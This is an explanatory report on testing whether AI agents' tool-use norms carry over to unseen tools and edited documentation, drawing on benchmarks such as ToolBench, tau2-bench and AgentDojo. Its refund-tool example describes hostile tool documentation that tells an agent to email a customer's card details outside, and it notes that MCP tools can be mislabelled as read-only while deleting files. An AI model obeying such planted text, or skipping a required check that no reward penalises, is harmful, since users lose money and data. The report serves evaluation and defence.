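# Testing whether tool-use norms transfer to unseen tools and perturbed interfaces

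## Tools, documentation and the norms of correct use

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools that look up an order, search the web, send an email or move money. The model cannot see inside these tools, so it works from a short text that gives each tool's name, purpose and inputs. Its calls must meet the standards set by that text and by the people the agent works for. These standards are tool-use norms, and they range from which unit of measurement to use to whether the agent may act at all.

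Agents often have to use tools that did not exist when their developers trained them, so it matters whether norms learned on some tools carry over to others. An agent that calls a familiar tool correctly may understand what makes the call correct, or it may be repeating a pattern from its training. To tell the two apart, researchers test agents on new tools and on familiar tools whose names, documentation or behaviour they have changed.

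### How an agent calls a tool

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a tool call in five steps. An application sends the model a request and a list of tools. The model replies with a structured call, which gives the name of a tool and a value for each of its arguments. The application runs the tool's code with those values and then sends the result back. The model then writes its answer or makes another call, and the process can repeat as often as the task requires. The model only writes text, and another program executes the calls.

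Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, put this in a compact notation. A tool is a set of four things, t = {n, d, p, e}: a name, documentation, parameters (the arguments) and the executable function. Given a user's request q and k available tools, the model M samples a sequence s from the distribution

P_M(s | q, (n₁, d₁, p₁), …, (n_k, d_k, p_k)).

This expression does not include the function e. The system computes the result r = e(args) only after the model has written a call, then appends it to the text from which the model continues. Before its first call, an agent can therefore learn about a tool only from its name, documentation and parameters, and from what training taught it about tools that look similar.

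A tool's name, description and argument list form its definition, or interface. Developers usually write the arguments as a schema, a machine-readable list of fields with their types. A weather tool might require a text field for the location and accept an optional unit, either "celsius" or "fahrenheit". Documentation is the text, in the definition or in a separate reference, that describes what the tool does and how the agent may use it.

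Anthropic's *Define tools* calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and asks developers to state when a tool should and should not be used. Its example of a poor description, for a stock-price tool, is the single line "Gets the stock price for a ticker." The good version adds that the ticker must belong to a company on a major US exchange, that the price is the latest trade in US dollars, and that the tool returns nothing else about the company. OpenAI suggests an intern test, which checks whether a person could use the function correctly given only the text the model gets. Real documentation often fails this test. Hallinan and colleagues point to older systems whose rules exist only as unwritten staff knowledge, and to search tools whose behaviour even their creators cannot fully predict.

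A model receives tool definitions as text in its prompt. OpenAI's software inserts them into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, in a syntax that the company has trained the model on. Anthropic's software also builds a system prompt from them. So even the definition of a wholly new tool reaches the model in a familiar layout.

### What the Model Context Protocol adds

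A developer who builds both an agent and its tools controls every word of the tool definitions. Developers lose that control when they use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which outside servers offer tools and their descriptions to agents. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, as Granados notes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026), and the current version dates from July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) defines a host as the application that contains the language model, a server as the provider of the tools, and a client as the component inside the host that connects it to the server. The client requests a list of tools with one standard message and calls a tool with another.

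Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out some details of the standard that bear directly on transfer. A server's list of tools may change over time. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so if two servers each offer a tool named "search", the client should tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix. The same tool can therefore have different names for different agents. When a call fails because a value is invalid, such as a departure date in the past, the client should pass the error message to the model so that it can try again.

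The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also changes who writes the documentation. A server can attach annotations to a tool, such as a hint that the tool only reads data. But the project's blog warns that an untrusted server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

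### A refund tool and four kinds of norm

An online shop might give an agent the tool issue_refund(order_id, amount). According to its documentation, the amount is in cents, and the agent may call the tool only after an eligibility check has shown that the order qualifies. If the shop owes a customer $25, the correct amount is 2500.

Correct use depends partly on form, since the call must include both arguments and the amount must be a number. OpenAI's strict mode, when a developer turns it on, ensures that the arguments fit the schema. But 25 and 2500 both fit the schema. If an agent enters 25 to refund $25, the customer gets 25 cents, and the result will still report success if the tool has no further checks. Norms about **how to fill in a call** therefore also cover what the values mean, which a format check can't verify. In this case, only the documentation gives the unit.

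An agent can also fill in a call correctly when it shouldn't be making that call. For example, it shouldn't call the refund tool for a customer who asks how long refunds take, which needs only an answer, or for one who wants a larger size, which needs a different tool. Norms about **which tool to choose, and when to call none,** cover these cases. One of them is least privilege, which means using the least powerful tool that suffices for the task. If the customer only wants to know whether an order qualifies for a refund, the agent should run the eligibility check rather than attempt a refund to see whether it goes through.

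Whether a call satisfies its **preconditions and permissions** depends on what happened before it. Two agents may write identical refund calls, but only the one that first ran the eligibility check has acted correctly. Permission can also come from a person. The Model Context Protocol specification requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but acknowledges that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. A developer can enforce such a norm in code instead. For example, the shop's software could reject every refund that lacks a recorded check. That is good engineering, but every completed refund would then comply with the rule, so the record of completed refunds could not be used to tell whether the agent had understood it.

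The remaining kind of norm concerns **how much authority documentation has over the agent**. The refund tool's description is a good authority on the unit of the tool's argument. But if it also contained an instruction to send customers' card details to an outside address, the agent should not obey it. Such an instruction would be hostile documentation, which is text written to steer the agent against its user's interests.

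Leading developers have published rules for handling tool outputs, but these don't settle how a model should treat tool definitions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, groups tool results with documents and search results, and directs the model to treat any instructions inside them as information, not commands. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a comparable document, ranks system messages above developers and developers above users, and gives tool outputs no authority by default. Tool definitions are harder to handle because they appear in system or developer messages, alongside binding instructions, yet under MCP a stranger may have written them. An agent that gave full authority to every sentence in those messages would be easy to hijack.

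An agent can also err by deferring too little. If the shop's developer wrote the eligibility rule, OpenAI's ranking does not let a customer waive it by typing "skip the check". A sensible agent therefore relies on documentation from a trusted source to learn how a tool works and what its owner permits, but does not let that documentation redirect the rest of its task.

### Two explanations of a correct call

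Developers teach tool use mainly by two methods, and each can produce correct calls for the wrong reasons. One is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example outputs. In trajectory-SFT, the examples are recordings of an agent's full runs, including every tool call and result. If every run gives amounts in cents, the model can learn to use cents without checking which unit the documentation specifies.

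Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on rewards for its own attempts, so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The reward depends only on what the developer measures. If a program scores each attempt by the shop's ledger afterwards and ignores the order of the calls, an agent that skips the eligibility check gets the same reward as one that runs it.

Developers also choose the situations they train a model in. Anthropic has reported that when it trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of its RL environments for harmlessness were chats without tool calls. Good conduct with tools therefore had to carry over, at least in part, from conversation. Anthropic says it later added tool definitions to these environments.

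An agent that has processed a thousand refunds without a mistake may understand the norms, entering 2500 because the documented unit is cents and running the check because the documentation requires it. It may instead be pattern-matching, choosing calls that resemble ones it has seen before, whatever the current documentation says. If the payment tools in its training counted in cents, and a check always came before a refund, pattern-matching would produce the same thousand correct calls. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in situations unlike those in training.

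The explanations predict different behaviour once someone edits the tool's definition. If the documented unit changes from cents to dollars, the correct amount becomes 25, and an agent that still enters 2500 pays out a hundred times too much. Edits like this test sensitivity because they change the correct behaviour. Renaming the tool without changing anything else tests invariance, since the correct arguments stay the same.

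The explanations differ in whether a call depends on the text now in front of the agent or on the agent's past calls. Both can apply to the same agent, which might read the unit from the documentation and run the eligibility check out of habit. Both also involve training, since a model learns from its training to read documentation.

### Conforming to a norm and following it

Philosophers have long distinguished behaviour that merely accords with a rule from behaviour guided by it. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, applies this distinction to language models, drawing on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. His example is an image-captioning program that outputs "there is a tiger" when shown a picture of a tiger. Its developers score it by how often its captions agree with a reference set, and a program that scores well conforms to the norm. Human speakers also treat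 norms as possible reasons for acting, which people can offer, request and challenge. Schlangen calls this norm participation.

In his account, a challenger may doubt that the conditions for applying the norm hold, or may ask why anyone should accept it ("Says who?"). At the refund desk, a challenger might ask whether the eligibility check really covered this order, or who decided that refunds need a check. An agent that participates in the norm could answer by pointing to the result of the check and to the shop's rule. It could also recognise a case in which the rule's author had no right to impose it.

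Schlangen considers the objection that a sufficiently accurate system would never need correcting, so its conformance would be indistinguishable from participation. He replies that this assumes a single set of correct norms, contained in the training data, and that few domains have one. The reply is weaker for some tool-use norms than for ordinary words. For example, whoever built issue_refund decided that the amount is in cents, and that isn't open to negotiation. The reply is stronger for norms about permissions and authority. People may disagree about whether a parcel that arrived a day late makes an order "eligible" for a refund, and records of past refunds may not contain the answer.

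Schlangen judged the systems of 2022 capable only of conformance. Present-day agents can explain a tool call when asked and revise it when corrected, and Schlangen thought that such abilities would go some way towards more meaningful language use. But an explanation given afterwards is weak evidence of why an agent made a call, because the agent can fluently cite the eligibility rule for a check it made out of habit.

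Experiments need a criterion for understanding that can be applied to an agent's calls. A workable one is that the agent understands a tool-use norm to the extent that its calls depend on whatever the norm makes relevant. The calls should change when the documented unit or the result of the check changes, but not when only the tool's name does. This should hold for familiar tools and for unseen ones, meaning those absent from the agent's known training data. Understanding is specific to each norm, so an agent may understand the norm about cents but not the one about eligibility. The criterion is fair only where the agent has access to the evidence it needs, so an agent can't be faulted for getting a unit wrong if the unit appears in no document, error message or result.

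This definition requires less than Schlangen's. An agent could satisfy it without being able to defend or dispute a norm. It also leaves out responsibility. In Schlangen's view, a system cannot bear commitments because it cannot suffer the consequences of breaking them, so the organisation that deploys it must answer for what it does. If the agent refunds $2,500 instead of $25, the shop bears the loss. The definition also does not cover what happens inside the model, where different processes may lead two agents to make identical calls.

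## What a transfer test can and cannot show in principle

More correct refunds with the same tool cannot show whether a model understands the tool or is pattern-matching. If the tool takes amounts in cents, a habit of entering cents gives the correct refund for every new customer and order number.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) treats a task as a function f_w, which assigns a correct output to each input x under a set of background conditions w. In the refund example, x is a customer's request, and w includes the unit in which the tool counts. Ordinary tests vary x and hold w fixed. A high score then suggests that the agent will do well on further requests under the same w, but it can't show whether the agent's calls depend on w. To find that out, a tester has to change w. A transfer test does this by putting the agent in conditions that differ from its training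 in a chosen respect, so that the tester can infer what it learned.

### Invariance tests and sensitivity tests

Suppose the agent's call h_w(x) matches the correct call f_w(x) under the original conditions w. The tester then changes w to w′.

In an **invariance test**, the change is irrelevant to the norm, so f_w′(x) = f_w(x), and the agent passes if h_w′(x) = h_w(x). For example, if issue_refund is renamed tool_17, the agent has to use the new name but should still call the same underlying function with the same arguments.

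In a **sensitivity test** the change is relevant, so f_w′(x) ≠ f_w(x), and the agent passes only if h_w′(x) = f_w′(x). If the unit changes from cents to dollars and the correct entry changes from 2500 to 25, an agent that enters 250 has reacted to the change but hasn't passed.

Neither kind of test is enough by itself. An agent that never reads its documentation will pass any invariance test that only rewords the documentation. An agent that changes its call in response to anything unfamiliar will pass a sensitivity test if the tester counts every changed call as a success.

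Testers also have to judge which changes are irrelevant, and tool names are hard to judge because they carry information. If a tester renames the refund tool delete_order and leaves its description unchanged, the name and the description conflict, and an agent that stops to ask which is right has behaved sensibly. A neutral name such as tool_17 avoids this conflict.

### Four policies and four tests

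Suppose that the shop owes a customer $25, that the order has passed its eligibility check, and that the agent also has a tool for sending email. Four agents handle the refund by different policies:

- One matches names. It looks for a tool whose name resembles a refund tool from its training, and fills in the call as it did then.
- One matches keywords in descriptions. A phrase about refunding an order triggers the familiar refund call, in cents, and a phrase about emailing something triggers an email.
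- One obeys documentation literally, whatever it contains.
- One follows the norm and weighs who has authority, so it trusts the description about the unit but not about whom to email.

The tester gives each agent the original tool, which counts in cents, a renamed copy, a copy that counts in dollars, and a copy with hostile documentation. The hostile copy also counts in cents, but its documentation includes an instruction to email the customer's card details to an outside address before every refund.

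| Policy | Original | Renamed | Cents changed to dollars | Hostile documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches names | Pass | Fail: finds no refund tool | Fail: enters 2500 | Pass: never reads the instruction |
| Matches keywords in descriptions | Pass | Pass | Fail: enters 2500 | Fail: sends the email |
| Obeys documentation literally | Pass | Pass | Pass: enters 25 | Fail: sends the email |
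| Follows the norm and weighs authority | Pass | Pass | Pass: enters 25 | Pass: refunds 2500, sends nothing |

All four agents pass on the original tool, so a score on familiar tools can't separate them. The hostile test is also misleading on its own. The name-matcher passes it because it doesn't read the text that contains the attack, so it scores the same as the agent that read the instruction and rejected it. A developer who looked only at this column could raise an agent's score by making it worse at reading documentation.

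The results become informative when the tester reads them across a row. The dollar and hostile tests together separate all four policies, but the renaming test is still useful because real agents can mix policies. For example, an agent might choose its tool by name and then read the description to find the unit. It would pass the dollar test, and only the renaming test would show that it chose the tool by name.

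### How far two passes should move an opinion

The table treats every result as certain. Real agents are erratic, so a result should only shift the tester's confidence, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration.

A tester considers it equally likely that an agent understands the norm about units and that it is pattern-matching. An agent that understands would pass the renaming test with probability 0.9 and the changed-unit test with probability 0.85. A pattern-matcher would pass the renaming test with probability 0.8, since many pattern-matchers go by keywords, and the changed-unit test with probability 0.1. If the agent passes both tests, the odds in favour of understanding become

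1 × (0.9 / 0.8) × (0.85 / 0.1) = 1.125 × 8.5 ≈ 9.6,

which is a probability of about 91%. Nearly all of the movement comes from the changed unit. A pass on the renaming test alone would take the tester from 50% to only 53%, while a pass on the changed-unit test alone would give 89%. The starting point matters too. A sceptic who gave understanding a 10% chance at the outset would end at about 52%.

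Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the tests are independent given each explanation, meaning that a tester who knew which explanation was true could not use the result of one test to better predict the other. This assumption can easily fail. Suppose that the 10% of pattern-matchers that pass the changed-unit test do so by reacting to the word "dollars". These are all keyword-matchers, so they also pass the renaming test. A pattern-matcher then passes both tests with probability 0.1 instead of 0.08, and the final figure falls from 91% to 88%.

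The assumption matters more when a tester repeats one kind of test. Two independent passes on changed units would raise a 50% probability to almost 99%. But if the same agents pass every time, the probability stays at 89% after the second pass, as it was after the first. Fifty tools with units edited in the same way may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

### When the changed task is also a harder one

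An agent may understand a norm and still fail because the changed version of the task is harder. In the example, this would lower the 0.85 chance that an agent that understands the norm passes. If the true chance were 0.4, a failure on the changed-unit test would lower the tester's confidence that the agent understands the norm from 50% to 40%, rather than to 14%.

Wu and colleagues ran into this problem with sensitivity tests outside tool use. They changed the background conditions of 11 tasks that language models did well and called the results counterfactual tasks. In one, models added two-digit numbers in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 was right 98.2% of the time in base 10 and 38.6% of the time in base 9. To check that models understood the new conditions, Wu and colleagues also gave them the easier task of naming the next number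 in base 9, under the same instructions. GPT-4 got 90% of these right, so it had mostly understood base 9. Wu and colleagues concede that the two kinds of addition may still differ in difficulty, for instance because sums in base 9 have more digits on average.

But difficulty doesn't explain the whole pattern. GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16, which needs six extra digit symbols, and only 56.5% in base 11, which needs one. Base 16 is common in computing and base 11 is rare, so the scores follow familiarity more closely than complexity. Putting 16 worked examples in the prompt also closed much of the gap, raising GPT-4's score in base 9 to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum and can occur together in the same model. The models tested date from 2023, so the test design carries over to present agents but the scores do not.

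A dispute over letter-string analogies shows how hard it can be to agree on what a failure means. In these puzzles, the solver might be told that a b c d becomes a b c e and asked what i j k l becomes. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved such puzzles about as well as people did. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 failed on simple variants while people still did well. One variant used a shuffled alphabet, which changed which letter came next.

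In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that a shuffled alphabet also requires the solver to count positions in a list, which language models did badly. They let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to look up the letters' positions. In the version published in 2025, GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of the puzzles, but with code it did about as well as people. When they told the code-running model not to run any code, it solved 22.5%, so the improvement came from running code. Webb and colleagues conclude that the models had failed at the side task of counting, not at analogy.

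Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that the puzzles don't require counting, because a solver only has to see which letter comes next in the alphabet on the page. GPT-4 could nearly always name that letter when asked directly. Its accuracy also dropped on grids of digits with one missing entry, where counting is a less obvious explanation. It fell from 81% to 48% when the gap was no longer always in the bottom right corner, while people's accuracy did not fall. GPT-4 had correctly located the gap in all nine trial grids. Yet its accuracy barely changed when symbols replaced the digits. An agent can thus be invariant to one irrelevant change and not to another, and a single average over both would hide this.

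The code experiment shows that an auxiliary step can cause most of a failure, but not that the original puzzles were unfair, since people managed them without code. Their fairness depends on whether finding the next letter in an unfamiliar order is part of the ability being tested, which no experiment can settle by itself. Auxiliary steps are somewhat easier to identify for tool-use norms. The norm includes reading the unit but not multiplying by 100, so a tester can give the agent a calculator without giving away the answer.

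Testers have other ways to separate difficulty from habit. They can change units in both directions, from cents to dollars for some tools and from dollars to cents for others. If agents fail in both directions whenever the documentation contradicts the usual unit, the arithmetic isn't the cause. Testers can also look at the wrong answers. An agent that struggles with the task might enter 250 or 0.25, but one that enters exactly 2500 has given the answer that was right before the change. The dollar version of the refund is if anything easier, because it needs no conversion.

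A transfer test can miss failures if its tasks are too easy. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) describes tests in which language models answer questions from tables whose contents contradict what the models learned in training. GPT-5.4-Mini lost no accuracy from the changed contents when it only had to look up one cell. On the questions that needed the most reasoning, its accuracy fell from 77.03% with the original tables to 58.11% with the changed ones. These questions were demanding in both conditions, so their length alone can't explain the drop. An agent might likewise read a changed unit correctly in a one-step refund but revert to the old unit in the middle of a long task.

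Wu and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, where a model gets around a changed task too easily. It may translate the new problem into the familiar one, solve that, and translate the answer back. For example, a refund agent could work out 2500 cents by habit, then divide by 100 because the tool description specifies dollars. This agent still meets the criterion for understanding, because its answer depends on the documented unit. Webb and colleagues make a similar point about their code-running model, and note that people also solve unfamiliar problems by recasting them as familiar ones.

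### Misunderstandings that people do not have

The tester could add a check like the one on base 9 by asking the agent, before the refund, which unit the tool uses. An agent may pass this check and still get the refund wrong, by answering "dollars" and then entering 2500.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of failures of this kind. An exam covers only a small part of a subject, and it works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Let F_h be the set of ways people interpret a concept, and f* the correct interpretation. A **keystone set** is a minimal set of questions such that any interpretation in F_h that answers them all correctly must be f*. For language models, the set of possible interpretations, F_l, may be different. A model could then answer every keystone question correctly and still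 have the concept wrong. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Where a model had given a correct definition, the researchers measured how often it then failed to use the concept. The failure rate was 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. Guessing would get 50% of the classification questions wrong, so they doubled that error rate to make guessing score 1. The 0.55 therefore corresponds to wrong answers on about 28% of questions.

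The theory's assumption about people is open to doubt. Students memorise definitions for exams and then fail to apply them, so a correct definition may not be a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same questions to people, but relied on examples of mistakes that, in their judgement, nobody who understood the concept would make. Their results therefore show a wide gap between defining concepts and using them in the models they tested, but not how much wider it is than in people. In a further analysis, they required models to classify several examples correctly as well as give the definition, but models that did so were only modestly more reliable on new examples.

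For tests of tool use, the gap between what an agent says about the documentation and what it does matters more than how the agent compares with people. A tester should therefore score the agent's calls and use its answers about the documentation only to check whether it received the information. If the agent says the unit is dollars but enters 2500 for $25, it read the unit and did not use it.

The idea of a keystone set also applies to the table of policies. The four tests separate the four policies in the table, but those policies are easy for a person to imagine. An agent might follow the unit when it appears beside the argument and overlook it when it appears in the tool's general description. The tester would classify that agent as a norm-follower or a pattern-matcher depending on where they put the word "dollars". In the Bayesian example, policies like this would raise the 0.1. If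 it rose to 0.4, two passes would bring the tester's confidence to about 71% instead of 91%.

Testers can reduce this risk by varying the wording and position of the relevant fact, and by combining changes that they would otherwise test separately. Some risk always remains, because for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all and fails elsewhere. A good result is evidence about the kinds of change the testers tried, and it is weaker evidence about situations less like those tested.

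### Tools that do not do what they advertise

Transfer tests also assume that the tools in the test work as documented. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, checked this assumption in four published benchmarks. They turned each tool's documented behavior into an executable contract, a list of conditions that a program can check. For three benchmarks, their program called each tool and compared the simulated world before and after the call. For the fourth, they read the code by hand. They confirmed seven defects among 34 tools that change the simulated world, and one problem in how a benchmark grades its tasks.

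One defect concerns the same kind of precondition that governs the refund tool. In tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, a telecom tool adds mobile data to a customer's line. According to its documentation, the line must be active, but the check was disabled in the code. When Bellibatlu and colleagues called the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 gigabytes, billed the customer $80 and reported success.

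They then took the 1,120 tasks whose reference solution uses this tool, and added steps to suspend the line before the call and reactivate it afterward. The benchmark gave full marks to all 1,120 runs, but to none once they had repaired the tool. With the original tool, then, an agent that breaks the documented precondition in such a run loses no marks. They built these runs to expose the defect, so the result doesn't show how often agents break the rule in practice, and none of the benchmark's own reference solutions triggers the defect.

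In AgentDojo, a security benchmark, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change something don't behave as documented. The true number may be higher, because the checking program misses many defects. It missed 33 of the defects that Bellibatlu and colleagues planted in real tools, and in 29 of those cases the contract covered the defect but no trial call triggered it. It also flagged two of five harmless cases they designed to look like defects. They chose some of the benchmarks because they already knew of problems in them, so the findings don't show how common such defects are in benchmarks generally.

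MedAgentBench simulates electronic health records. When an agent submits a change to a record, the benchmark replies that the request "executed successfully", but no record changes. The paper discloses this simplification, but the agent isn't told. The grader then uses the success message as evidence. The score still measures whether the agent wrote the expected request, which is often what a transfer test is meant to measure. It can't show whether an agent would notice that a change had failed, because the benchmark falsely reports success every time.

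A mismatch between a tool's documentation and its code can even reverse the result of a sensitivity test. Suppose that a tester changes the refund tool's documentation from cents to dollars but forgets to change the code. To refund $25, an agent that follows the documentation enters 25, and the customer receives 25 cents. An agent that ignores the documentation enters 2500, and the customer receives $25. A grader who checks only the shop's ledger will pass the agent that was pattern-matching and fail the one that understood the norm.

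Testers can catch such errors before they test any model by running two scripted agents through every task. One makes the correct call for the changed tool, and the other makes the call that used to be correct. In a sound sensitivity test, the first script passes and the second fails. In an invariance test, a script that makes the original call under the tool's new name should pass. If any script gets the wrong result, the tester has to fix the tool or the grader before testing models.

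## Benchmarks with held-out tools and documentation-only use

If an agent correctly calls a tool it has never seen, using only the tool's documentation, it must have taken at least part of the call from that text, because it has no memorised call to repeat. Researchers have built benchmarks on this idea since 2023, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a new tool.

### Documentation against demonstrations

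In early 2023, developers usually taught a model a new tool by putting a few worked examples, or demonstrations, in its prompt. *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* (Hsieh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared demonstrations with documentation on six tasks. Three of the tasks were answering science questions, solving maths problems about tables, and checking statements about pairs of images, each with a set of 7 to 20 tools. GPT-3.5 did about as well with documentation alone as with 16 demonstrations on the table problems and 12 demonstrations on the image pairs.

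The three tasks differ in how well they test whether a model uses documentation. On the science questions, GPT-3.5 scored 78.25% with neither documentation nor demonstrations and 79.91% with documentation, so a correct answer is little evidence that it used the text. On the image pairs, documentation raised its score from 0% to 63.40%.

For a larger test, Hsieh and colleagues created 200 cloud-computing commands by renaming Google Cloud's, and wrote 50 questions that each needed at least two commands. They scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model leaves out required commands or adds wrong ones. GPT-3.5 scored 0.13 with no help, at most 0.19 with demonstrations, and 0.45 with documentation. Adding demonstrations to the documentation lowered the score slightly, to between 0.42 and 0.44. Scores rose as the model saw more of each document, up to about 600 words,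 and then declined.

One of the model's mistakes shows it relying on habit. A question required the option `--port`, which the demonstrations did not cover. The model wrote `-P`, the equivalent option in a common Linux command for copying files, when it had only the demonstrations, and `--port` when it had the documentation in its prompt. This is a single example, but it is informative because habit and documentation led to different answers.

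### Three levels of novelty in ToolBench

Hsieh and colleagues did not train their models on tools, so they had to assume which ones were unfamiliar. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) controlled part of the training. They collected 3,451 tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where developers sort tools into 49 categories such as finance and weather. They used ChatGPT to write requests for these tools and to search for sequences of calls that fulfilled them. They named the resulting dataset ToolBench and trained a small open model, LLaMA-2 7B, on 126,486 of the solved requests to produce ToolLLaMA.

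They then tested ToolLLaMA on new requests for tools in its training data, new tools from categories in that data, and tools from categories absent from it. The table gives the percentage of single-tool requests each model completed. All the models used the same search method, which let them abandon a failing attempt and try another.

| Model | New requests | New tools | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|
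| ToolLLaMA | 57.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 |
| ChatGPT | 54.5 | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4 | 60.0 | 71.5 | 67.0 |

ToolLLaMA did no worse on new tools than on familiar ones. However, the requests differed between test groups, and those for new tools were probably easier, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 also did better on them. ToolLLaMA scored 2.5 points above ChatGPT on new requests for familiar tools, 4 below on new tools and 1.5 above on new categories of tools, so even relative to ChatGPT its performance did not decline steadily.

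The test was lenient in other ways. Qin and colleagues gave each model the functions already marked as relevant to the request, so it did not have to find a new tool among thousands. ChatGPT judged the results and agreed with human annotators 87.1% of the time on whether a model had completed a request, but a completed request does not guarantee that every call followed its documentation.

Later benchmarks have replaced much of this design. StableToolBench (2024) keeps ToolBench's test groups but makes them more stable, since the tools on RapidAPI change over time. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent research, lists AppWorld and τ-bench among the newer benchmarks that check the state of a simulated world after the agent acts. *ACCORD* (2026) notes that agents in AppWorld do not know the tools or the data formats in advance.

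Models that score high on these benchmarks may score lower when only the tasks change. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes a method for generating tasks that require a wider range of tool-use patterns. Models with near-perfect scores on tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark, did worse on an extension built with this method.

### How to keep a tool out of training

To build a held-out split, researchers choose the test tools and then remove every training example that involves them. Removing only the test questions could leave other examples that teach the same tool.

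ToolBench includes a pool of generated requests that researchers use to train retrievers, which are programs that pick a few candidate tools from a large catalogue to show to the agent. Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta (2026) found in *STUN-Bench* that this pool contained, word for word, all 729 StableToolBench requests they examined. It also contained other requests, labelled with the correct answer, for every tool needed in the two single-tool groups described as unseen. Even after they deleted copies and near-copies of the test requests, a simple classifier that linked words to tool labels chose a correct tool 81.7% of the time, 23 points more than their best system with a language model.

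The audit covered the requests and their labels, not the solved requests that Qin and colleagues used to train ToolLLaMA, so it doesn't show that ToolLLaMA's scores were inflated. But it undermines claims about unseen tools by anyone who trained a model on the raw pool.

In their own split, Chakraborty and colleagues held out 172 tools. They removed 20,289 requests labelled with one of these tools and another 83,114 that named one in their text or accompanying data, which left 90,704 requests for training. Removing the labelled requests mattered most. When they removed only the requests that named a held-out tool, systems built on the remaining pool still had labelled examples of the held-out tools and found those tools far more often.

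They also measured how much exposure helps by training two copies of one retriever on 87,599 requests each, with the held-out tools excluded from only one copy's training data. Given only descriptions at test time, the copy that hadn't trained on the held-out tools ranked a correct one among its top five candidates for 87.3% of requests, compared with 92.9% for the copy that had. Training on the tools therefore added about 5.6 points (95% interval 3.2 to 8.2), so most of the retriever's success did not depend on it.

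Even these 172 tools are new only to the retriever and the store of past requests. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, uses vast amounts of text, which may have included descriptions of these tools. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026), an experiment on making agents forget chosen information, has the same problem. Its check for side effects used 40 tasks with four families of tools that did not occur in the second stage of training. They included an airline-booking interface and a simulated command line, which could easily have appeared in some form in the model's earlier training. The check can show that the second stage did little damage to general tool use, but not that the model can handle tools unlike anything in its training.

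### Sorting new tools by resemblance

A tool that never appeared in a model's training can still be nearly identical to one that did. ToolBench's categories are a crude guide to similarity, since a finance tool and a sports tool may work in almost the same way. In *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured similarity tool by tool. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and compared the lists for pairs of tool documentation to get similarity scores.

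The training tools came from ToolBench and the test tools from ToolHop, a benchmark of multi-step questions with more than 3,000 tools. The test tools fall into three groups of low, medium and high similarity to the training tools, each with about a third of the total. For example, a tool that extracts the first letter of a text had a similarity score of only 0.56 with one that returns a random word with a given beginning. A pair that scored 0.86 shared terms such as "occupation" and "title" in their documentation.

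Gao and colleagues compared two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The baseline learned from runs that went straight to the solution. The other version, ToolMaster, learned from runs in which a stronger model first tried out the tools and corrected its own errors. ToolMaster called the required tools successfully more often than the baseline in every group, with the largest gains in the low and high groups.

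On 330 questions that required tools from all three groups, the baseline also called high-similarity tools more often than the others, whereas ToolMaster called all three groups about equally. Nothing in the questions called for this preference for tools like those in training, but pattern-matching would produce it. Pattern-matching might also explain why ToolMaster gained so much in the high-similarity group, because a model that has learned to use a similar tool may reuse an old call where the new tool needs a slightly different one. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute this gain to less overfitting, meaning less dependence on the particular runs in the training data.

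Such dependence can lower scores on other benchmarks. Training on recorded solutions raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 43.43% to 53.84% on StableToolBench, which shares its source with the training data. The same training lowered the model's score from 69% to 65% on TMDB, a film database with more than 50 functions. With FTRL, a reinforcement-learning method, the model scored 58.39% on StableToolBench and 56% on TMDB. With ToolMaster, it scored 66.37% and 86%. However, every method improved the model's score on ToolHop, so narrow training does not always hurt performance elsewhere.

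ToolMaster's success with unfamiliar tools is weak evidence that it reads documentation well, because it can learn how a tool works by calling it and seeing the result. In some settings, a trial call would itself break a norm. For example, an agent that tried out a refund tool would send a customer money. Gao and colleagues warn of such side effects.

### Finding tools from memory without knowing what they do

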